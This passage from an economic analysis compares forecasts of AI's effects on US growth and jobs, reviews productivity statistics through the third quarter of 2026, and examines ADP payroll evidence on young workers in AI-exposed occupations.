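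Tasks in GATE are complements, as in the formula for bottlenecks, but growth can still become very fast before AI can do every task. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is one half and AI can do half of all tasks in unlimited amounts. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining half, which doubles the human work on each remaining task. Because the automated tasks are also no longer scarce, total output can rise fourfold. If the change took ten years, output would grow by about 15 percent a year. With AI doing 90 percent of tasks, the limit rises to a hundredfold. These are upper limits, since chips and electricity are limited, but they show that a model with serious bottlenecks can still produce growth several times the historical rate.

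When growth takes off in GATE depends above all on how much effective compute full automation requires. Nobody knows that amount, so the user has to assume it. A user who thinks human-level AI is close will get explosive growth soon, while a skeptic can delay it by decades. In its basic form, the model also leaves out law, regulation and the slow reorganization of firms, the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor consider decisive. GATE is useful for working out what a belief about AI implies for growth, but its dates are not independent evidence for that belief.

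### Fast job loss with people still in control

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known forecast about young workers. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, or between mid-2026 and mid-2030. Amodei also expects AI to become extremely capable soon, but this forecast depends only on employers finding that a model can do a beginner's work for less money, not on AI escaping human control or multiplying the world's growth rate.

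Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would probably not be enough to produce the forecast's 10 percent unemployment. About 17 million Americans are aged 22 to 25. Even if all of them worked, half of them in white-collar jobs, and half of those jobs disappeared, about 4 million people would be out of work, or about 2.5 percent of the US labor force. Unemployment of 10 percent would therefore also require heavy losses among older workers, or a much broader definition of "entry-level". Evidence that employers have stopped hiring graduates would support the prediction about entry-level jobs but add little support for the one about unemployment.

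High unemployment would be easy to notice, because since the Second World War the US rate has reached 10 percent only in 1982–83, in 2009 and during the pandemic in 2020. But Amodei said AI *could* cause such high unemployment and gave no probability, so a low rate in 2030 would count against his forecast only to the extent that readers take "could" to mean "probably will".

A darker version became popular in February 2026. Fortune (2026) describes an essay by Citrini Research, a finance newsletter, in which AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Well-paid people lose their salaries and default on their mortgages, and the stock market falls by 38 percent. Gizmodo's *An AI Thought Experiment on Substack Is Sending The Stock Market Spiraling* adds that the essay is set in June 2028, with US unemployment at 10.2 percent after layoffs that began in early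 2026. Productivity is booming, but Citrini calls the extra production "ghost GDP" because the income from it goes to the owners of computing power rather than to ordinary consumers.

The essay is a thought experiment, and its economics are shaky. National accounts count output when somebody buys it or a firm adds it to its inventories, so production cannot keep booming for long if demand has collapsed. Still, the essay is a useful comparison with *AI 2027*, where job losses come with a historic stock market boom. The two scenarios of rapid automation make opposite predictions about share prices and share only the prediction that productivity and job losses would rise together.

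### What Narayanan and Kapoor commit themselves to

In their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic and social effects to be slow, "on the timescale of decades", and reject a fast takeoff outright. They predict that controlling AI systems will make up a growing share of people's work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan summarizes the outlook for labor as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

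They attach no growth rate, productivity gain or employment figure to any year, partly on principle. In their guide in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a powerful technology's social effects emerge from complicated interactions between the technology and its users, so they can't be inferred from what the technology can do. For example, chatbot companions surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many expected did not happen. On this view, even the next three to five years are hard to predict, and would remain so if AI stopped improving today.

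The November 2026 restatement by Kapoor and colleagues also gives no number. Its four theses include the familiar one that human and organizational change will set the pace, but none gives a date or repeats the earlier estimate of "decades". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced the theses along with a new nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, which will study how fast AI spreads, what holds it back and whether it can improve itself.

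"AI as Normal Technology" counts the internet as a normal technology, which allows a rough estimate by analogy. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the information technology boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. The view is presumably consistent with AI having anything from no visible effect to an effect of that size, and perhaps a somewhat larger one. Growth at several times its usual rate within a few years would be hard to reconcile with it.

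Some economists who also expect gradual effects give figures, such as Acemoglu's 0.66 percent over ten years. Karger and colleagues cite a projection from the Wharton Budget Model that AI will make US GDP 1.5 percent larger by 2035 and 3.7 percent larger by 2075. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth over ten years in the most exposed countries. The upper end of that range would be a large change by the standards of recent decades, while the Wharton figure would be barely noticeable.

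### The forecasting survey

The survey by Karger and colleagues is the best source of numbers. From October 2025 to February 2026, they collected forecasts for the US economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 from policy organizations, so they are not a sample of fast-takeoff forecasters. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly from a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Respondents took about eight hours on average. They received historical data and had to explain their answers, and the researchers asked them to reconsider forecasts that contradicted each other.

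Respondents first gave their overall expectations for 2030 and 2050. They then answered again under three assumptions about how capable AI would be by 2030:

- With slow progress, AI is a good assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
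- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, compresses years of research into months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could match people's cost and reliability, but respondents could assume that firms would be slow to use it. On average, economists put the probability of slow progress at 39 percent, moderate progress at 47 percent and rapid progress at 14 percent. Superforecasters put the probability of rapid progress at 13 percent.

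The table gives each group's median forecast in percent, with the forecast under rapid progress in parentheses. Growth figures are yearly averages for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, and participation figures are for the start of 2030 and 2050. Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
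| GDP growth to 2030 | 2.5 (3.3) | 2.5 (3.7) | 2.5 (3.7) | 2.4 (3.5) |
| GDP growth to 2050 | 2.5 (3.5) | 3.0 (5.3) | 2.5 (4.0) | 2.8 (4.5) |
| TFP growth to 2030 | 1.2 (2.0) | 1.2 (1.9) | 1.0 (2.0) | 1.0 (2.0) |
| TFP growth to 2050 | 1.5 (2.5) | 1.7 (2.5) | 1.0 (2.2) | 1.3 (2.5) |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 61.0 (59.1) | 61.1 (60.0) | 62.0 (59.0) | 62.0 (60.6) |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 58.3 (55.0) | 60.0 (54.0) | 58.2 (54.6) | 60.0 (57.7) |

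The overall forecasts are only a little above the growth rates of the previous five years, when GDP grew by 2.4 percent a year and TFP by about 1 percent. They are more optimistic than most official projections, though. Eight of nine government and private forecasts of GDP growth for 2025–2029 lie between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the Congressional Budget Office expects TFP growth of about 0.8 percent.

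For the rapid-progress forecasts, economists in the survey were told to assume that machines would be better than people at most tasks and cost no more. They still expected growth of only 3.3 percent before 2030 and 3.5 percent two decades later, less than the average of about 4 percent between 1951 and 1973. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by some of the researchers, lists the economists' reasons. Many pointed to the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an aging population, trade wars and the possibility of social unrest.

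Slow adoption explains the economists' forecast for 2030 better than their forecast for 2050. Firms would have no time to respond by 2030, but by 2050 they would have had twenty years to use machines that can do most work as cheaply as people. In the growth models, even partial automation on that scale produces much faster growth. The economists may have good reasons to expect bottlenecks to last that long, and they may also have found it hard to take the scenario literally. They were quite uncertain themselves, with a typical range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress. Some of the AI experts forecast growth far above 10 percent.

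Karger and colleagues also found that respondents' disagreement about long-run outcomes comes more from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from different views of how fast AI will improve. Better models alone are therefore unlikely to bring the respondents into agreement, and evidence on economic effects matters more.

The economists were far less worried about jobs than Amodei. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they expected unemployment of about 6 percent in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. They expected a larger effect on labor-force participation, because people who give up looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed. They forecast that participation would fall from 62 percent in early 2026 to 55 percent in 2050 under rapid progress, and to 59.2 percent under slow progress. The researchers attribute the difference of about 4 points,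 or roughly 10 million workers, to AI, but caution that worlds with fast and slow AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

The economists also did not expect office work to shrink much. Under rapid progress, they forecast that white-collar jobs would still make up about a fifth of the labor force in 2030 and 2050, while the share of manual and industrial jobs would fall from about 13 to 8 percent by 2050. Their predictions of which occupations would grow by 2030 had no visible relationship with the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, although they did expect fewer clerks. If they are right, researchers who compare employment across exposure quintiles should expect to find little difference by 2030.

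The survey has some weaknesses. Only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed it. The economists were younger and more often European than the population they were drawn from, though the researchers adjusted for this. The prizes rewarded good explanations rather than accurate forecasts. The survey closed in February 2026, so the answers do not reflect AI models released since then, and the same people might now give rapid progress a probability above 14 percent.

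A more serious problem for testing the two sides is that their forecasts overlap heavily. In the economists' pooled forecasts of average annual GDP growth through 2029, 80 percent of the probability lies between 0.7 and 4.6 percent overall, and between 1.2 and 6.4 percent under rapid progress. If both ranges are treated as bell curves around their medians, average growth of 4 percent would be only about 1.15 times as likely under rapid progress as under the overall forecast. Ordinary growth through 2027 would not rule out the rapid forecast either. If GDP grew by 2.5 percent a year from 2025 to 2027, growth of 4.5 percent in each of the next two years would still bring the five-year average to 3.3 percent.

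### The forecasts side by side

Statistics published by the end of 2027 should cover GDP through the third quarter of that year and employment through November. The last column of the table shows what these statistics could settle.

| Forecaster | Indicator | Size | Date | Can anyone check it before 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | US stock prices | Up 30% | During 2026 | Yes |
| *AI 2027* | Hiring of new programmers | "Nearly stopped" | July 2027 | Yes, though without an exact threshold |
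| *AI 2027* | GDP | "Ballooning" | December 2027 | No, fourth-quarter figures come out in 2028 |
| *AI 2027* | Economic growth rate | About 32 times faster | Over a few years, mostly after 2027 | No |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | No economic figure | Median mid-2028 | Only if it arrives early |
| GATE | Economic growth rate | Several times historical rates | Depends on the user's assumptions | No |
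| Amodei | Entry-level white-collar jobs | Half gone | Mid-2026 to mid-2030 | Only if it happens early |
| Amodei | US unemployment | 10–20% | Mid-2026 to mid-2030 | Only if it happens early |
| Citrini, in Gizmodo | US unemployment | 10.2% | June 2028 | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative economic effects | No number | Over decades | Only very fast growth could count against it |
| Acemoglu | TFP | Up 0.66% in total | Over ten years | No |
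| Wharton Budget Model | US GDP | 1.5% larger | 2035 | No |
| OECD | Labor productivity growth | 0.4–1.3 points a year higher | Over ten years | No |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | US GDP growth | 2.5% a year, or 3.3% with rapid AI progress | Average for 2025–2029 | Partly, but the ranges overlap |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | US TFP growth | 1.2% a year, or 2.0% with rapid AI progress | Average for 2025–2029 | Partly |
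| Economists in Karger and colleagues | US labor force participation | 61.0%, or 59.1% with rapid AI progress | Start of 2030 | No |

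## US productivity statistics through the third quarter of 2026

US nonfarm businesses raised their output per hour at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *News Releases* page. Economists had expected 2.8 percent, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) reports. An annual rate is the growth that a full year at the same pace would bring, so the actual rise from the second quarter was about 0.9 percent. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.1 percent. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter.

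The quarterly and yearly figures suggest quite different conclusions about AI. If the quarterly growth rate of 3.6 percent lasted, it would exceed that of the computer boom of 1995 to 2004, when US productivity grew by about 3 percent a year. The yearly rate of 2.1 percent is higher than the roughly 1.5 percent a year of 2005 to 2019 but no higher than the average since 2019. The yearly figure is more reliable because quarterly rates often swing by several percentage points.

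### Capital, the workforce and TFP

Each year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) splits labor productivity growth into three parts. Capital intensity is the contribution of extra equipment, buildings and software per hour worked. Labor composition is the contribution of a more experienced or better educated workforce. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the remainder. The figures below, in percentage points a year, come from the BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) and cover private nonfarm business, which excludes government enterprises. The periods follow business cycles, so the boom of 1995 to 2004 is split between the first two columns.

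| | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity growth | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Capital intensity | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Labor composition | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Since 2019, US labor productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster than in the previous business cycle, and total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for 0.4 of those points. TFP growth slowed in 2024 and again in 2025, while AI models improved enormously and more firms began to use them. If AI were the main cause of the faster growth since 2019, TFP growth should have risen in those two years.

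The 2025 figure of 0.8 percent is also below the annual averages that economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast for 2025–2029, which were 1.2 percent overall and 2.0 percent with rapid AI progress. The other four years would have to average 1.3 percent to meet the first forecast and 2.3 percent to meet the second.

Labor composition is relevant to the dispute over young workers because BLS gives more weight to hours worked by better-paid groups, so a workforce with fewer beginners counts as more labor per hour. If firms stopped hiring graduates, output per hour could rise even though nobody had become better at their job. BLS notes that this happens in recessions, when young and less educated workers are more likely to lose their jobs. Labor composition contributed only 0.1 point more to productivity growth in 2025 than in 2024, so any change in entry-level hiring has done very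 little to raise national productivity in this way.

The detailed figures for 2024 show little effect of the AI construction boom on capital intensity, where one would expect it to appear. Information processing equipment, which includes computers, contributed 0.1 point to productivity growth that year, compared with 0.5 points a year in the 1990s. Intellectual property, including research and software, contributed about 0.7 points. The stock of computers, adjusted for price and quality, grew by 5.0 percent, compared with 28.6 percent a year in the 1990s, when each new generation of machines was much faster than the last.

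BLS has not yet published the same detail for 2025, when companies were spending much more on data centers. In the preliminary total, capital input grew by 2.7 percent in both years, which gives no sign of a surge. But that total is based on six broad types of asset instead of the usual 90, so the detailed figures could change that result.

### Industries that make AI, use AI or do neither

If AI is raising national productivity, the gains should be largest in industries that produce it or use it heavily. On November 20, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published estimates of total factor productivity (TFP) for major industries in 2025. According to a summary by Targeted News Service, TFP rose in only 7 of 19 industries, with the largest gain in wholesale trade. The previous year's BLS report, *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), found gains in 13 of 21 industries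 in 2024, led by retail trade and farming.

Wholesalers do use AI, for example to predict orders, but few people would have picked them as the leading beneficiaries. Some of the gain may also be a recovery, since TFP in wholesale trade had fallen by 1.2 percent the year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 1. Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* (2025). The same table gives gains of 6.0 percent in retail trade and 4.2 percent in farming. Industries with a lot of AI-exposed office work did much worse: TFP rose by 1.2 percent in professional and technical services and 0.8 percent in information, and fell by 0.8 percent in finance and insurance. BLS revised the 2024 estimates in March 2026, so small differences between industries mean little, but retail's lead over these office-based industries was large.

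The table gives labor productivity figures for narrower industries, taken from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). For most of these industries, the long-run average starts in 1987.

| Industry | Main link to AI | Growth in 2025 | Long-run yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software publishers | Make it and use it | 12.9% | 9.7% |
| Commercial banking | Much exposed office work | 3.2% | 2.6% |
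| Engineering services | Much exposed office work | −0.2% | 1.1% |
| Line-haul railroads | Mostly physical work | 11.3% | 3.3% |
| Couriers and messengers | Mostly physical work | −8.5% | −2.3% |

Software publishing is the best candidate for a visible AI effect. Its output grew by 12.1 percent in 2025 while hours fell slightly, and its productivity grew faster than in 2024, when it rose 4.0 percent. But software productivity was already growing very fast before language models existed. If AI caused all of the 3.2 points by which 2025 growth exceeded the long-run average, and software is about 2 percent of the economy, AI added about 0.06 points to national productivity growth. Railroad productivity grew nearly as fast in 2025, mainly because railroads cut hours by 8 percent.

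The gains were also not especially widespread. Labor productivity rose in 15 of the 30 service industries that BLS covers in this release and in 39 of 80 manufacturing industries, although it rose in 35 of 46 wholesale and retail industries. In wholesale trade as a whole, it rose 4.4 percent, as output grew 3.1 percent and hours fell 1.2 percent, according to the May issue of *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026).

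BLS has stopped publishing productivity figures for accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll services because its source data changed. Those figures would have been particularly useful, since much of the work consists of routine clerical tasks that AI should be able to speed up.

Professional and technical services, which include law, consulting and computer systems design, offer somewhat better evidence for AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) found that this industry accounted for about 0.2 of the 0.3-point increase in TFP's contribution to growth between the 2007–19 and 2019–24 periods. But the broader group of professional and business services had been improving for decades. In the BLS's *Total Factor Productivity Major Industry Contributions to Output*, its yearly contribution rose from −0.11 points in 1990–2000 to 0.12 in 2000–07 and 0.23 in 2007–19. The increase since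 2019 could continue that trend, and half of the 2019–24 period had passed before ChatGPT appeared.

According to the same BLS page, TFP grew 1.03% a year during the technology boom of the 1990s. Manufacturing contributed 0.64 points and trade 0.52, partly offset by small losses elsewhere. American factories were making much better computers and chips at lower cost, and retailers and wholesalers were learning to use computers to manage their stock. The AI boom largely lacks this contribution from manufacturing because companies abroad make most of the advanced chips. Manufacturing's contribution had already fallen to −0.07 points in 2007–19. A productivity boom from AI would therefore have to come mostly from the firms that use it, and the gains from using computers were slow to arrive.

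### Other ways to raise output per hour

BLS lists many influences on output per hour, including investment, capacity use, how production is organized and workers' effort. Several of these could have raised the recent figures even if AI had made no one more efficient.

Data centers are the most obvious example. Building one adds to both output and hours worked, so it raises national productivity only if those involved produce more per hour than the average worker. Once the data center is running, a few hundred employees can look after equipment worth billions of dollars, so output grows with hardly any extra hours and labor productivity rises.

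Imported equipment makes the first of these effects smaller than headlines about AI spending suggest. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

If a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $6 billion. GDP therefore rises by only $4 billion, the value of the work and materials supplied in the United States. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, argued in early 2026 that AI investment had added almost nothing to US growth in 2025, largely because imports offset it.

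The imported servers still count as American capital once they are installed. If the data center then earns $3 billion a year after paying for electricity and other supplies, GDP rises by $3 billion and labor productivity goes up. But if wear on the equipment and the cost of financing it also come to about $3 billion, growth accounting attributes the whole gain to capital, and TFP does not change. TFP rises only if the owner or its customers get more out of the computing power than it costs.

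Weak hiring can raise productivity too. If a firm with 100 workers sells 3 percent more and hires nobody, its output per worker rises by 3 percent. AI may have made this possible, but the workers may also have had time to spare or worked harder. Using spare time or working harder would also raise measured TFP, because BLS counts hours and not effort. In *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (Marketplace, 2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics said that hiring had been relatively weak in 2026 and that total hours were growing more slowly than in earlier years. GDP grew in the third quarter at its fastest pace of the year. But Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo said that low job turnover may be holding productivity back, because fewer people move into work that suits their skills.

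The frozen job market could also explain a decline in labor's share of output that might seem to be evidence of AI replacing workers. Employees' pay fell to 52.9 percent of the value of business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947 (Nordqvist 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). The share probably fell again in the third quarter, when labor costs per unit of output declined at an annual rate of 0.7 percent while prices rose. Automation would reduce labor's share, but so would a lack of hiring, because workers have difficulty getting raises when few other firms are hiring.

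Machines and buildings can also be underused. When a half-empty warehouse fills up, output rises without new capital, and the gain counts as TFP. In the third quarter of 2025, output grew at an annual rate of 5.4 percent and hours worked by only 0.5 percent, according to the first estimates in *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*, an article from the Productivity Institute, a British research organization. Either AI or fuller use of existing capacity could produce that pattern.

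Finally, average productivity changes when work moves between industries. Suppose half of all hours are in an industry that produces $100 an hour and half in one that produces $50, for an average of $75. If 2 percent of all hours move to the first industry, the average rises 1.3 percent, to $76, although nobody works more efficiently. Recent shifts have probably lowered the average. In the BLS industry table for 2024, labor input grew fastest in health care, by 3.7 percent, and health care uses a lot of labor per dollar of output. Shifts between industries are therefore a weaker explanation for the recent gains than the others.

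### The case that an AI effect is already visible

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who helped develop the productivity J-curve, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI had begun to raise US productivity. Government statisticians had just cut their count of recent job growth by about 400,000, while estimates of GDP growth for the end of 2025 were around 3.7 percent. Brynjolfsson used these figures to calculate that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade. He thought the economy might be leaving the dip of the J-curve and starting to see returns from AI.

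In January 2026, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* had already linked productivity growth of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to heavy investment in AI. Neither that article nor Brynjolfsson's argument isolates AI's contribution. Brynjolfsson's calculation measures total productivity growth, and his case for AI as the cause rests mostly on timing and evidence from individual firms.

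Later data confirmed part of the calculation. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. This raised estimated average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. But output growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 was much weaker than expected. Nonfarm business output rose at an annual rate of 1.5 percent, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). Average productivity in 2025 was 2.1 percent higher than in 2024, so the acceleration was about half of what Brynjolfsson had calculated.

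The lower estimate of hours may be partly wrong. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* points out that many employers include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they report to BLS but omit them from state unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. BLS uses the insurance reports to correct its headcounts. If the number of omitted workers grew in 2024 and 2025, the correction removed hours that people had worked and overstated productivity growth. The Productivity Institute does not estimate the size of this error, so the problem calls for caution about the productivity figures but does not refute them.

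The quarters since February provide a further test. The table gives growth at annual rates, using the latest estimates cited here. The figure for early 2026 is the rate needed for 2.1 percent growth over the year to the third quarter. The last column averages each quarter with the three before it.

| Quarter | Productivity growth | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 4.1% | |
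| Third quarter of 2025 | 5.2% | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | About 0.9% | About 3.0% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | About 2.5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 2.1% |

If firms had begun earning large returns from AI in 2025, year-over-year productivity growth should have held steady or risen in 2026. It has fallen since the first quarter, even with the strong third quarter included. The two very good quarters of 2025 also followed a bad one. The Productivity Institute's *Q2 2025 US productivity growth rebounds in 2025 second quarter* reports that productivity fell at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the first quarter of 2025, when importers were rushing to bring in goods before new tariffs. Part of the apparent takeoff was a recovery from that disruption. The article also said that the gains might be cyclical, though new technology could be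 starting to contribute.

The longer acceleration in productivity began too early for AI to have started it. Sandy Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates it to the beginning of 2023 and puts productivity growth from then to the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7 percent a year. At the start of 2023, ChatGPT had been public for only a few weeks, and hardly any firm had reorganized its work around it. The starting date also raises the measured growth rate, because some of the growth since then was a recovery from 2022, when falling total factor productivity took 1.6 percentage points off business output growth.

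Productivity growth has averaged about 2.2 percent since 2019, well above the 1.5 percent of the previous cycle, and it was still 2.1 percent in the latest year. Skeptics have difficulty explaining this, because a rebound from a bad year or quarter should fade and firms cannot postpone hiring forever. Something has probably improved more lastingly. AI could have taken over from other causes as they faded, but national totals would look much the same if it had not.

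AI's contribution to productivity growth so far is probably small, perhaps a few tenths of a point a year. TFP growth in 2025 was 0.2 points above its 2007–19 average, and in 2024 and 2025 together it was a little over half a point above. AI's effect could be larger than these differences if it is offsetting a decline elsewhere, but they suggest how large an effect could easily go unnoticed.

Dutch data also suggest that productivity growth above 2 percent does not require an American-style AI boom. Labor productivity in the Dutch commercial sector rose by 2.5 percent in 2025 while people worked fewer hours, according to ActuMa's *Arbeidsproductiviteit stijgt, maar groei komt met minder gewerkte uren* (2026). Trade and manufacturing contributed most. One good year in a small country is weak evidence, and Dutch manufacturing includes ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most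 advanced AI chips. The gains may therefore come partly from AI investment elsewhere, even if Dutch workers' own use of AI contributed little.

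## Payroll records of young workers in AI-exposed jobs

An effect too small to detect in national productivity statistics could still show up among beginners in AI-exposed jobs. The best-known study of these workers is "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first released in August 2025. Their latest revision, from August 2026, finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

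### The sample

The data come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million people in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 through June 2026, so that new ADP clients aren't mistaken for new hiring. They count full-time employees under 70, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million people a month. In their November 2025 version, the sample included 250,000 to 350,000 people aged 22 to 25. The government's monthly household survey, by comparison, reaches between 23 and 48 software developers of that age.

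ADP assigns more than 7,000 job titles to occupations, and the researchers use ratings from Eloundou and colleagues to sort the occupations into quintiles of AI exposure. The quintiles differ widely in number of workers. On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which tracks a similar sample, the most exposed fifth of occupations had 38 percent of the workers in November 2022, and the least exposed fifth had 6 percent.

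About 30 percent of the records lack a job title. The researchers fill the gap with the worker's most recent known occupation or, failing that, the next one. They conclude that their findings don't depend on this choice, though it does affect the size of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 12 percent with both kinds of filling, by 7 percent with earlier records alone and by 8 percent with no filling. Using later records probably makes recent employment look too low, because many people hired in 2022 have a later record but someone hired last month does not. Less exposed jobs have the same problem, so it should distort the gap between the two groups less than it distorts the decline.

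### Where the 19 percent comes from

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two quintiles of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 exposed jobs young workers held at the start, they held 89 at the end. They would have held 110 if employment in those jobs had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones, so the shortfall is 21 jobs out of 110, or about 19 percent.

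So only about half of the kept-pace gap is a decline. The rest is growth in other occupations that these did not share. This makes the gap sensitive to where young people go instead. If a student who would have become a programmer becomes a nurse, exposed jobs lose one worker and less exposed jobs gain one, so the gap counts the same person twice. For every 100 young workers in the 2022 sample, exposed jobs lost about six and less exposed jobs gained about four, so the total fell by only 2 percent. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found no meaningful change in how often workers moved between quintiles, but that measure misses people who choose a different first job.

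Young people's employment grew much less in the top two quintiles of AI exposure than in the other three. In a version of the sample that goes back to 2018, it grew about as fast in the second and third quintiles as in the first, which is the least exposed. Compared with the first quintile, it grew 14.5 percentage points less in the fourth and 17.9 points less in the fifth. The third quintile includes nurses and truck drivers, the fourth financial analysts and hotel desk clerks, and the fifth accountants and receptionists. AI may affect hiring only above a certain level of exposure, but jobs in the top two quintiles also have other things in common, such as a lot of office work, that could also explain the gap.

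The decline is fairly widespread across exposed occupations. Employment of young workers rose in only about 30 percent of occupations in the most exposed quintile, compared with about 60 percent in the least exposed. Software development had one of the clearest declines. By September 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its late 2022 peak. AI can do little of the work of health aides, and employment in that occupation grew faster for young workers than for older ones.

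### Why the headline rose from 13 to 19 percent

The first version of the study reported a relative decline of 13 percent with data through July 2025, and the November version reported 16 percent with data through September. Both figures came from a regression that compares exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. If a firm cuts hiring by a fifth across all jobs, the regression counts the cut as a firm-wide change, not an effect of exposure. The 19 percent figure is a simple comparison of growth rates across the whole sample. By that measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so about 2 points of the rise from 13 to 19 percent come from changing the measure and 4 from a wider gap.

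The 2025 headline figures also look slightly too high. The estimates behind them were about 12 and 15 log points, a unit economists use for proportional changes. These correspond to declines of about 11 and 14 percent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the new measure because it requires no modeling choices, which is a real advantage. They also reran the old measure, the first version's regression, on data through June 2026, after they had improved their matching of occupations and started filling in missing ones. The estimated decline in the most exposed quintile fell from 11 percent to 5 percent and was no longer statistically significant. In the fourth quintile it was 12 percent, slightly more than before. With looser rules about which firms to include, the declines are about 7 and 11 percent, both significant. The within-firm evidence still points in the same direction, but it supports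 a smaller gap than 19 percent.

The researchers' claims became more cautious even as the headline figure rose. In November 2025 they described their results as consistent with AI having begun to affect entry-level employment "significantly", a word the 2026 revision drops. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call the results descriptive patterns, not causal estimates. The pattern mostly holds after controlling for interest rates and remote work but weakens after controlling for education, and exposed jobs were already on a different path before ChatGPT. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls, and that something other than AI probably caused the earlier declines.

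### Readings since the revision

ADP and the Stanford lab now update the main series every month. When the dashboard launched in June 2026, Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away." According to ADP Research, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 4.3 percent in highly exposed jobs over the year to June and was flat in the least exposed jobs. That fall is almost exactly enough to widen the kept-pace gap from 15 to 19 percent. The past year's widening therefore seems to come from falling employment in exposed jobs, and little of it from growth elsewhere.

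Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard*, ADP's monthly summary, that young people's employment in exposed jobs was 3 percent lower in July than a year earlier. July was the 34th month in a row with a yearly decline. The decline was smaller than in June, but the difference is too small to show that the decline is slowing, particularly since the set of firms in the dashboard changes slightly every month.

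The July figures for people aged 26 to 30 may be more important. Their employment fell by 2.1 percent in highly exposed jobs and rose by 1.8 percent in the least exposed ones, a difference of 3.9 points in one year, compared with 3 points for the younger group. Some people who failed to get an exposed job at 23 are now 26, so a gap that began with beginners should gradually move up the age range even if employers treat older applicants the same as before. A widening gap among people in their late twenties therefore would not by itself show that AI had started to replace more experienced workers.

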